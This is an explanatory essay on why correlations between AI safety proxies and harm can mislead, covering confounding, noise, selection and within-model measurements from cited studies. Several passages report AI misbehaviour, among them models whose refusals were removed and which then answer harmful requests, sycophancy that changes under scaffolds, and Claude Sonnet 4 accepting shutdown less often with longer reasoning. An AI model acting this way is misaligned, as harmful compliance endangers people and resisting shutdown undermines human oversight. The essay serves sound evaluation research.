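A company that works hard on safety may train its models to refuse harmful requests and also filter dangerous material out of the training data. Refusal training raises the proxy score and filtering lowers the baseline, so the covariance between them is negative. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Google consistently in its top tier and suggested the companies' different priorities as a reason. This is plausible, but the evaluation did not measure safety effort.

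Safety effort is a confounder if the question is how making one model refuse more would change the harm it causes. A regulator might instead ask how harm would change if companies had to spend more on safety. Refusals are then one of the ways spending affects harm, so adjusting for the refusal score would remove part of the effect.

The covariance can also be positive. *The Role of Conditional Likelihoods in Latent Variable Modeling* notes that people may choose the value of a predictor based on what they know about their own baseline. For example, a developer that discovers its model is dangerous may give it extra refusal training. The models with the most refusals would then include the most dangerous ones, and refusals could look useless or harmful on the leaderboard even if they reduced harm in every model.

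More capable models may do better on a proxy that requires understanding the question, and they are also better at completing harmful tasks. The sign of the covariance depends on the proxy, so it is hard to guess. Safety results for the 26 small models in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* varied by benchmark and model family, with no consistent trend by size, although accuracy on the bias test BBQ rose more steadily with size.

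Capability is a confounder when it comes from the initial training and influences both the proxy and risk. If a developer raises the proxy score by letting the model reason for longer, the model also becomes more capable, and the change affects risk through that added capability. Adjusting for capability would then hide a danger that the developer has created. Refusal training may also lower a model's scores on capability tests, so capability measured on the finished model may be partly a result of the training the analyst is studying.

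**Release date** can stand in for confounders. Newer models may benefit from better safety methods, which lower baseline harm, and their training data are more likely to contain the benchmark's questions, which raises the proxy score. Together, these can produce a negative covariance between score and harm even if the score has no effect on harm. But if a company delays each model until it passes both a refusal test and a test of harmful behaviour, release date is a common effect of both results, and comparing only models released in the same month could create an association between them.

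Adjusting for differences across models removes confounding only from factors the analyst has measured. Comparing units within one model removes confounding from all of a_j, measured or not, although factors that vary between units can still confound the comparison.

An analyst who has only averages can still ask how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (Strezhnev, 2026) explains Cinelli and Hazlett's method for answering this. The bias is the product of two slopes. The first is how much the outcome changes with the confounder when the predictor is held fixed, and the second is how much the confounder changes with the predictor. If safety effort lowers risk and is associated with more refusals, the bias is negative.

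The method also gives a "robustness value", the smallest share of variance that the confounder must explain, both in the predictor and in the part of the outcome that the predictor leaves unexplained, to reduce the slope to zero. For a leaderboard with no other adjustments, this value is 52 per cent for a correlation of −0.6 and 27 per cent for one of −0.3. Reversing the sign would require a larger share. Fifty-two per cent is a lot for any single factor to explain, but the confounder here stands for everything that differs between models and developers, so a correlation of −0.6 is not especially safe from confounding.

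The analyst should calculate the robustness value from model averages. A confounder that is constant within a model cannot explain why that model's answers differ, so calculating the value from individual answers makes the result look too fragile. Strezhnev found this in a study of sea-level rise and attitudes to climate policy, where counties correspond to models. Only about a third of the remaining variation in attitudes was between counties, and correcting for this raised the robustness value from 7.4 to 12.7 per cent.

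### Scores at a ceiling

A leaderboard correlation can be near zero even when risk changes with the proxy inside every model. If the four models' baselines fell by 5 points from one to the next instead of 15, the drop would exactly offset the within-model slope of 0.5, and all four models would have the same mean risk.

A within-model correlation can also disappear because a test is too easy. Suppose the proxy in the four-model example cannot go above 75. Models 1 and 2 are unaffected, but models 3 and 4, the two safest, score 75 at every setting, so their within-model correlations are undefined. The between-model correlation is still −0.91, even though a developer could move model 3 or 4 to the riskier setting without changing its proxy score.

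A risk outcome can stay at zero in the same way. In *Strangers to Themselves*, five model listings, including both settings of Sonnet-5 and of GPT-5.5, showed no misbehaviour on a test of agentic misalignment with 24 conditions and 20 samples per condition. If we treat these 480 samples as independent and equally likely to show misbehaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent. This test therefore can't show a difference in rate between a model's two settings, though a harder test might.

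### Noisy averages

A model that refuses 90 per cent of 100 prompts has a standard error of 3 points. If the models' true scores also have a standard deviation of 3 points, half the variance in leaderboard scores is noise. A true correlation of −0.8 with a perfectly measured risk would appear as about −0.57. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* ran only ten evaluations per model and found no significant differences after correcting for the number of comparisons, despite a 34-point gap between the best and worst averages. With ten pass-or-fail items per model, a gap between 50 and 84 per cent would have a standard error of about 20 points.

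Noise also weakens within-model correlations. *Strangers to Themselves* flagged six combinations of model and test in which behaviour did vary between conditions, but sampling error was about as large as the variation. In these cases, even a perfect prediction could have reached a correlation of only 0.50 to 0.70 with the measured behaviour.

Noise shared by the proxy and the outcome can reverse a correlation across models as well as weaken it. If researchers measure both in the same runs and average n random runs per model, the covariance of the averages is roughly the true between-model covariance plus the within-model covariance divided by n. With the four models one point apart, the true between-model covariance is −1.25 and the within-model covariance is +5.33. A team that ran each model once, at a random setting, would on average find a positive relation across models. Averaging ten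 runs per model would usually restore the negative one. A correlation across a leaderboard of single runs can therefore partly reflect variation within models, even though users take it to describe differences between them. Measuring the proxy and the risk in separate runs avoids this.

Errors by an automated judge can push the slopes within and between models in opposite directions. Webster shows this for a yes-or-no exposure that researchers misclassify equally often in every group, regardless of the outcome. In his example, the true slope is 0.7 both within and between two groups, and the researchers misclassify 20 per cent of both the exposed and the unexposed. The slopes within the groups fall to 0.31 and 0.20. The slope between the groups rises to 0.7/0.6 = 1.17, because the errors bring the groups' average exposures closer together without changing their average risks. If a judge mislabelled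 refusals in this way, the proxy would look more strongly related to risk across the leaderboard and less strongly related inside each model.

### Which models reach the leaderboard

Developers can create a correlation between refusals and harm by choosing which models to release. In a hypothetical set of 100 candidate models, the two are unrelated. Half the models have high refusal scores and half have low scores, and half of each group are harmful. Developers withhold the 25 harmful models with low scores. Among the 75 they release, half of those with high scores are harmful and none of those with low scores are, so high refusal and harm have a correlation of +0.5. This effect, called Berkson's paradox, doesn't change the slope within any model.

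Selection on the proxy alone is less harmful. If developers release only high scorers and the relation is linear, the slope across the released models stays about the same, but the correlation weakens because the scores vary less. Halving the standard deviation of the scores would reduce a correlation of −0.7 to about −0.44.

The overall trend also depends on which models are included. In *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022), the overall trend between properties of translation models' weights and translation quality was the opposite of the trends within groups. Models trained with unusually large learning rates, which translated badly, strongly influenced the overall trend. On a leaderboard of mostly polished models, a few old or experimental ones could similarly determine the slope of the overall trend.

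When models are ranked by noisy scores, the top score also tends to be too high, because the leading model is probably there partly by luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated its size by drawing random samples of a benchmark's tasks, ranking the models again on each sample, and measuring how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. They then scaled this excess to the size of the full benchmark. Across 14 benchmarks, the top score was too high by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, the two leaders' score of 79.2 per cent was about 0.9 points too high. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

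The highest proxy scores are inflated and the lowest are deflated, so proxy scores are more spread out than the true ones, which makes a slope across models look shallower. A developer who picks the highest scorer and tests it again should expect a lower score even if the model has not changed.

Some of the selection happens before anyone outside the company sees a score. According to *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026), Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a platform where models compete in pairs, and released the best. If 27 variants are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score will be too high by about 2.0 standard errors on average. The excess falls to about 1.5 standard errors if the errors have a correlation of 0.46, and to about 0.6 if the correlation is 0.90.

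Yang and Chen found both of these correlations in one family of models trained from the same base. Across all the test questions pooled together, correctness on individual questions correlated 0.90 between variants. But the leaderboard they studied averages the scores of separate benchmarks, and a benchmark with few questions has a noisy score. In this family, a mathematics test with 8.6 per cent of the questions contributed about 91 per cent of the variance of the combined score, and the variants' errors on that score correlated only 0.46. The pooled correlation was also higher because some benchmarks are easier than others for every variant, which adds covariance between benchmarks. An analyst who used the pooled correlation would underestimate the effect of selection. The difference can go the other way, however. When Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects of the larger test instead of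 single questions, the correlation on the combined score rose to 0.92.

They also checked 394 claims that one model beats the model ranked next to it, and found that 391 lacked statistical support even without allowing for hidden selection. These were capability scores, but a safety leaderboard with similar margins would have the same problem. Ordinary noise alone therefore makes most neighbouring ranks uncertain, and selection matters mainly for the few gaps that do have statistical support.

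### When the two slopes agree

Firebaugh's rule implies that the between-model slope in the basic model equals b if and only if the baselines are uncorrelated with the mean proxy scores. The baselines can still vary widely, in which case the leaderboard correlation would be weak, but the leaderboard slope would still equal b on average.

If the slope b differs between models, a model's average risk also includes its departure from the average slope multiplied by its mean proxy score. The sum of this product and the model's baseline must then be uncorrelated with the mean proxy scores across models. This would hold, for example, if both the baselines and the slopes varied independently of the proxy.

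The relation inside the models must also be close to a straight line. Suppose the risk of every answer is its proxy score squared, divided by 100. One model always scores 50, so its average risk is 25. Another scores 20 on half of its answers and 80 on the rest, so its average score is also 50, but its average risk is 34. The average risks differ even though both models follow the same rule, because the rule is curved.

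Finally, the averages must be accurate, the models must face comparable prompts, and whether a model is listed must not depend on both its proxy score and its risk. Researchers cannot confirm most of this from the averages alone, but they can make extra refusal training unrelated to the baselines by randomly choosing which of many different models get it.

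## Measurements inside single language models

Algebra gives the conditions under which a leaderboard correlation would reverse inside a model. Finding out whether it does reverse requires measuring the same two quantities both across groups and within them. Several recent studies have done this, although most of the outcomes they measured have little to do with safety.

### A reversal across three models

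*Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, which reported the reversal among African languages, examined how to choose a language for training a model when developers lack labelled text in the language they need, as they often do. The unit of analysis was an ordered pair of languages. The researchers trained a model to recognise names in the first language and tested it in the second, so the outcome was a measure of capability rather than safety. Twelve languages make 132 ordered pairs, so three models gave 396 data points.

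Their best predictor for this task was a similarity gap. A language model represents each sentence as a vector, a long list of numbers. The gap is the average similarity between a sentence's vector and its translation's vector, minus the average similarity over all pairs of sentences. A large gap means the vectors of a sentence and its translation are, on average, much more similar than those of sentence pairs in general.

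| Model | Correlation of gap with performance | Average gap | Average performance (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfriBERTa | +0.60 | 0.035 | 0.35 |
| AfroXLM-R | +0.37 | 0.010 | 0.55 |
| Serengeti | +0.51 | 0.004 | 0.52 |
| All 396 points | −0.18 | | |

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the model misses names or marks the wrong words. The correlation is positive within every model but negative in the pooled data, so this is a full Simpson's paradox.

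AfriBERTa causes the reversal because it has the largest average gap and the lowest average score. But a gap of 0.035 doesn't mean the same thing in every model. If all of a model's vectors point in nearly the same direction, even unrelated sentences look similar, and the gap has to be small. AfriBERTa's low scores probably have other causes. It is the smallest of the three models, and its original training data covered only six of the 12 languages, compared with nine for AfroXLM-R and 12 for Serengeti. These factors are all constant within a model, so they belong in the baseline.

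The within-model correlation is the useful one for choosing a training language. With AfriBERTa, the language with the largest gap was the best choice for half of the 12 target languages, compared with 9 per cent for a random pick. Someone who trusted the pooled correlation would have picked the language with the smallest gap.

The evidence about differences *between* models is much weaker because there are only three models. Their averages have a correlation of −0.95, but with three data points, two unrelated variables would show a correlation at least that strong about one time in five. We therefore can't tell whether models with large gaps generally perform worse.

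### A relation between languages that vanishes inside them

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers hope to catch dangerous behaviour by reading it. This works only if the answer depends on the written reasoning. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, using four models of 4 to 8 billion weights. They gave the models the same 1,347 multiple-choice questions in eight languages, including English and Yoruba. In one test, they replaced a single word of the reasoning with its opposite and recorded how far the probability of the model's original answer fell. The outcome is a safety proxy, since they did not measure harmful behaviour.

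The study compared this reliance on reasoning with the model's confidence in its answer, measured by log probability. On factual questions, the correlation was −0.97 across the eight language averages but −0.01 across answers within one language. Models relied more on their reasoning in languages where they were less confident, but within a language they did not rely on it more for less confident answers.

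Resck and colleagues explain this by how much a model knows in each language. A model ignores the altered word when it can recall the fact, but has to follow its written reasoning when it cannot. The altered word noticeably lowered the answer's probability for 4 per cent of answers in English and 35 per cent in Yoruba. Knowing less in a language would thus lower the model's average confidence and raise its average reliance on the written reasoning, without the two being correlated across answers within that language. If so, a developer who relied on the language averages and trusted the written reasoning more when the model seemed unsure would gain nothing within a single language.

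The −0.97 correlation is across languages, and each language's average mixes answers from all four models, so it is not a between-model correlation. For the developer of one model, a language is more like a setting. A correlation across one model's eight language averages would be a within-model correlation across settings, while a correlation across its answers in English would be one across prompts. The study suggests that these two correlations can differ greatly, but the models may not all behave alike. On knowledge questions, the average rank correlation between reliance and the amount of text available in a language ranged from −0.51 for Gemma to +0.04 for Qwen.

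Resck and colleagues call the result a Simpson's paradox, which they define as a trend across groups that disappears or reverses within them. The result is closer to Robinson's problem than to Simpson's, because −0.97 is a correlation of averages, not of the combined data. If languages accounted for 5 per cent of the variance in both quantities, Robinson's equation would give a pooled correlation of only about −0.06. As Resck and colleagues acknowledge, the trend disappears within groups but does not reverse.

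They found the same contrast across 216 combinations of test, measure and type of question, where the absolute correlation averaged 0.47 between languages and 0.06 within them. Part of this contrast comes from the number of points. Two unrelated variables have an average absolute correlation of about 0.31 across eight points, but only about 0.03 across 1,000 answers. Chance could therefore account for much of the 0.47 average, though it would very rarely produce a correlation of −0.97.

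Two features of the data could also have hidden a relation within languages. The models usually gave their own answer a probability close to 1, so many answers hardly differed in confidence. The models also produced valid reasoning and a valid answer for 97 per cent of the English questions but only 35 per cent of the Yoruba ones, and the missing Yoruba answers might have shown a different relation.

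### When the share of variance is known

*Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (Ogunade, 2026) reports the between-group share of variance together with the correlations. The units were 9,000 test questions in 15 African languages, again grouped by language. Each question asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The outcome was how much the probability of the correct answer rose when a larger model replaced a small one. The study was about saving computation, not about safety.

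The predictors were statistics of a language model's internal vectors for the words in each question. Angular dispersion measures how much these vectors differ in direction, effective rank is roughly the number of dimensions they use, and spectral concentration is the share of their variation along the main dimension.

| Statistic | Variance between languages | Pooled correlation | Within-language correlation |
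|---|---|---|---|
| Angular dispersion | 76% | +0.296 | +0.061 |
| Effective rank | 4% | −0.009 | −0.127 |
| Spectral concentration | 3% | +0.044 | +0.099 |

Angular dispersion's correlation with the outcome was nearly five times as strong in the pooled data as within languages. Effective rank was the better predictor, but its relation to the outcome was visible only within languages, so an analyst choosing between the two by their pooled correlations would have kept angular dispersion.

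Ogunade used 27 statistics from three models to test whether the share of variance can be used to estimate how misleading a pooled correlation is. The share correlated with the size of the distortion (+0.415), but the 95 per cent interval ran from −0.03 to +0.74. Almost all of the relation came from one model, where the correlation was +0.92, compared with +0.13 in each of the others.

Robinson's equation suggests that the share of variance between languages can't predict the distortion from pooling by itself, because the distortion also depends on how strongly the outcome clusters by language and on how the language averages correlate. The equation doesn't fit the published figures exactly. With languages accounting for 12.6 per cent of the variance in the outcome, it would require a between-language correlation of about 1.5 for effective rank, which is impossible. The mismatch probably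 arises because the shares describe the raw statistics, while the correlations use ranks and adjust for the small model's confidence, the length of the text and how finely the model splits words. Ogunade recommends publishing the share of variance beside any pooled correlation. This would help, but the row for effective rank shows that pooling can distort a correlation even when the share is small.

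The results also depended on the choice of outcome. Ogunade repeated the analysis with a second outcome, whether the larger model turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. The two outcomes had a correlation of 0.655. Within languages, angular dispersion in a deeper layer of the model had a correlation of +0.029 with the first outcome, which could be chance. Its correlation with the second was −0.066, too far from zero to plausibly be chance. A safety team would also have to choose whether to measure the probability of a harmful answer or whether the model's most likely answer is harmful.

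### A signal whose sign depends on the model

Even when each correlation is computed inside a single model, its sign may differ between models. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, studied language models that carry out tasks in several steps. The unit of analysis was a decision point within a task. At each one, they recorded the model's entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words. They then measured how much the result improved when the action was chosen after extra computation, such as trying out several actions in advance, compared with the model's first choice. This study doesn't measure safety either.

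| Task | Qwen3 | Phi-3.5 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking facts (FEVER) | −0.119 | −0.156 | +0.428 |
| Multi-step questions (HotpotQA) | −0.327 | +0.184 | −0.346 |
| Programming (APPS) | +0.317 | −0.024 | −0.249 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | +0.133 | +0.335 | +0.287 |

All of these rank correlations except −0.024 are statistically significant. Extra computation tends to help when Llama-3.1 is uncertain about a fact, but tends to do harm when Phi-3.5 is. The average of the three correlations for fact checking is +0.05, which would wrongly suggest that entropy is uninformative. When Li and colleagues acted on the wrong sign by reversing the rule for when to use extra computation, the success rate fell by 23 to 37 percentage points in tasks where the signal was strong.

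They explain the differences by a mixture of two kinds of decision. In some, the model is unsure because several good options exist, so trying them out helps. In others, it lacks the information it needs, and more computation only adds to the confusion. If the slope is +β for decisions of the first kind and −α for the second, and a share p are of the second kind, the overall relation is roughly

β − (α + β)·p

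If α and β are both 0.4, the result is +0.2 when a quarter of the decisions are of the second kind and −0.2 when three-quarters are. A model that knows more about a subject should face fewer decisions of the second kind, so the sign of the result can differ between models on the same task.

The explanation is plausible but partly circular, because Li and colleagues define the second kind as decisions with a negative slope, whatever the cause. However, they derive further predictions from the explanation and report that held-out data confirm them. They also call the pattern Simpson's paradox, but it isn't one in the strict sense, because the relation has opposite directions in the two kinds of decision.

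### Altered versions of one model

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* comes closer to the developer's question because its risk outcome is harmful compliance, measured as the share of 20 harmful requests that a model answers, and because several of its 14 models are versions of one another. The proxy measures how clearly a model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless requests. Across the 14 models, those with higher proxy values tend to comply less, with a Pearson correlation of −0.55. The rank correlation is −0.42 and is not statistically significant.

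The published figures for each model give a regression slope of −7.8, so one more unit of the internal measure goes with 7.8 percentage points less compliance. We can compare this prediction with what happened when developers or outsiders changed a single model:

| Change to one model | Internal measure | Harmful requests answered | Change predicted from the 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, trained to follow instructions | 0.48 → 8.37 | 88% → 30% | −61 points |
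| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to follow instructions | 0.69 → 5.67 | 75% → 57% | −39 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, refusals removed (first version) | 5.67 → 3.33 | 57% → 93% | +18 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, refusals removed (second version) | 5.67 → 5.45 | 57% → 97% | +2 points |
| Gemma-2-9b-it, refusals removed | 4.66 → 4.54 | 5% → 100% | +1 point |

In the first two rows, the developer's ordinary training raised the internal measure and reduced compliance, as the comparison between models would suggest, and the prediction for the smaller model is almost exactly right. The prediction fails badly in the last two rows, where compliance rose by 40 and 95 points while the internal measure fell only slightly. The uncertainty in the measure is several units wide, so these two small falls may be just noise.

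Harmful behaviour can change a great deal without a corresponding change in the proxy, though none of the rows shows a clear sign reversal. Five of the 14 models are versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and the correlation across them is only −0.06, although any correlation from five points is very imprecise. Without the three versions that had refusals removed, the correlation across the panel is −0.77. The internal measure would therefore have looked better if the panel had excluded tampered models, even though its purpose is to find them.

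These comparisons also don't show what would happen if someone changed the internal measure itself. In the last three rows, researchers tried to change the refusals and observed whether the measure also changed.

### Scaffolds and answer formats

A developer can also change how a model behaves without changing its weights by running it inside a scaffold, which is software that controls what the model sees and how it works through a task. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, first directly and then inside three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored evaluations. Within each model, the deployment setting varies. The outcomes are safety scores, with no separate measure of harm.

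A scaffold called map-reduce splits a question into parts, has copies of the model work on them and combines their answers. Gringras used it on a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. With the scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers fell by 16.8 percentage points, while Llama 4's rose by 18.8 points. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier account of the project, gives the change as 49.0 to 32.2 per cent for Opus and 11.0 to 29.8 per cent for Llama 4.

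The scaffold shrank the difference between the two models from 38 points to about 2. Someone who chose Opus for its much better direct score and then ran it inside this scaffold would have gained almost nothing on this test. Neither change is visible in the average over models, where non-sycophantic answers made up 33.8 per cent of the total without scaffolds and 34.5 per cent over all four conditions.

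The test format seems to be part of the cause. When map-reduce splits a multiple-choice question, it usually drops the answer options, so the copies of the model answer an open question instead. Gringras also compared the two formats on the same items. Open questions raised the non-sycophantic share by 19.6 points and the score on a bias test by 4.8 points, but lowered the score on a test of general knowledge by 9.2 points. Because a program reads the multiple-choice answers and another language model judges the open ones, Gringras attributes these gaps to measurement rather than to a change in how safe the models are.

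A proxy and a risk outcome can correlate across one model's settings merely because the answer format changes. If both tests are multiple-choice and one setting removes the options, both scores may shift together even though the model would behave the same in use. The answer format would then be a confounder within the model, and comparing the model only with itself would not remove it.

The scoring method can also change a result. Gringras found that identifying refusals by keywords, instead of using a language model as judge, would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. The study of 14 models identified refusals by searching for typical phrases. Spot checks supported that method, and a rise from 5 to 100 per cent is too large to be an artefact of it, but some of the smaller differences might be.

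Even when a change has an obvious purpose, it can be hard to predict whether it will improve or worsen a given model's scores. According to the earlier account, instructions to check answers for bias worsened scores on the bias test by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral, while neutral instructions had almost no effect. Gringras has since revised some of the project's other figures, so the exact sizes of these effects are less certain than their direction.

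### Reasoning length

The developer in the opening example of a misleading leaderboard correlation might raise a model's refusal score by letting it reason for longer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) varied reasoning length within each of nine models by asking the model to think for a short or a long time and giving it a matching limit. Their tests included 15 sets of questions about attitudes that could be dangerous in an advanced AI system. One set is about whether the model would object to being switched off.

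Longer reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4 look worse, as it accepted being switched off in 60 per cent of its answers with the least reasoning and 47 per cent with the most. OpenAI's o3 looked slightly better, as its acceptance rate rose from 72 to 76 per cent, while DeepSeek R1 stayed at 71 to 72 per cent.

Gema and colleagues chose this set of questions because its trends were the clearest. Trends on most of the other sets were flat or too noisy to interpret, and with 15 sets and nine models, a few trends could appear by chance. The answers are also statements about a hypothetical situation, and Sonnet 4's long reasoning often included doubts about whether its stated preference was real. The answers show that a proxy changed within one model, but not that the model would act differently if someone tried to switch it off.

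Other evidence points to a more general effect. Gringras and colleagues found that longer written reasoning reduced safety in 13 models. The two results are compatible, because reasoning could increase compliance with harmful requests while leaving a model's stated attitudes unchanged.

### Why tests inside one model are hard

Detecting a change in how often a rare harm occurs requires very large samples. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 10 per cent of runs, and a new setting halves that rate. About 430 runs at each setting would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the harmful action occurs in one run in 1,000, detecting the same halving takes about 47,000 runs at each setting. Researchers can use harder tests that provoke more harm, but they then need a reason to think the setting has the same effect on ordinary requests.

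The rarity of harm also makes correlations across single runs look negligible. Suppose half of a model's runs contain a written warning, and the warning halves the rate of harm from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent. The correlation between warning and harm across runs is then only −0.009. Averages over many runs don't have this problem, as with Lupia and McCue's large voting districts, so slopes or rates are better to compare than correlations.

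The relation between a proxy and risk is also hard to estimate when the proxy barely varies. The standard error of a slope is inversely proportional to the spread of the proxy, so if the spread halves, a researcher needs four times as many runs for the same precision. If a model refuses 97 per cent of harmful requests at one setting and 99 per cent at another, a researcher can learn little about what would happen if it refused 70 per cent. Extreme settings can widen the range, but the relation may not be the same there as in normal use.

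Running each prompt many times can also give a false sense of precision, because answers to the same prompt resemble one another. Suppose a developer runs 20 prompts 50 times each, and half of the variance in the outcome lies between prompts. The 1,000 runs then estimate the model's overall rate of harm only about as precisely as 39 independent runs would. Comparisons of two settings on the same prompts are less affected, because the differences between prompts cancel out, but a conclusion about prompts in general still rests on a sample of 20 prompts.

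Ogunade shows that treating questions in the same language as independent can change a conclusion. One model was 2.2 percentage points more accurate than another over 9,000 questions. Resampling individual questions gave an interval of 0.9 to 3.5 points, which suggests a real difference. Resampling whole languages first gave −3.5 to +8.3 points, which includes zero. A claim about African languages in general needs the wider interval, because only 15 were tested. Resck and colleagues also avoided counting every answer as separate evidence when they tested whether reliance depends on how much text a language has. They compared their result with all 40,320 ways of assigning the eight amounts of text to the eight languages. By contrast, the 132 language pairs in *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* come from only 12 languages, so its within-model correlations are less precise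 than they would be with 132 independent pairs.

With enough data, a relation can also be highly statistically significant but too weak to be useful. Ogunade's correlation of −0.127 had a p-value below 10⁻³⁰, but no rule based on the internal statistics or the small model's confidence did better than sending every question to the larger model.

A proxy can relate to an outcome differently when researchers change it than when they only observe it. Gema and colleagues studied reasoning length both ways. In one setup, they let models reason freely, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. On simple counting questions with five distracting pieces of mathematics, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 per cent for its shortest answers to 30 per cent for its longest. This fall did not appear when they instead asked for more or less reasoning.

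One proposed explanation is that models may manage their reasoning worse when left to themselves. Another is that length was partly a symptom of failure, since a run that has already gone wrong may continue for longer while the model tries to recover. Asking a model for more reasoning need not make it go wrong. Ranking answers to the same question holds the model and the prompt constant, but it can't separate these explanations.

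Deliberately changing a proxy usually changes other things too. An instruction to think harder lengthens the reasoning, but it also adds words to the prompt. Each scaffold in Gringras's experiment came with its own internal prompts, so the experiment measured the effect of the whole scaffold, not of dividing the task alone.
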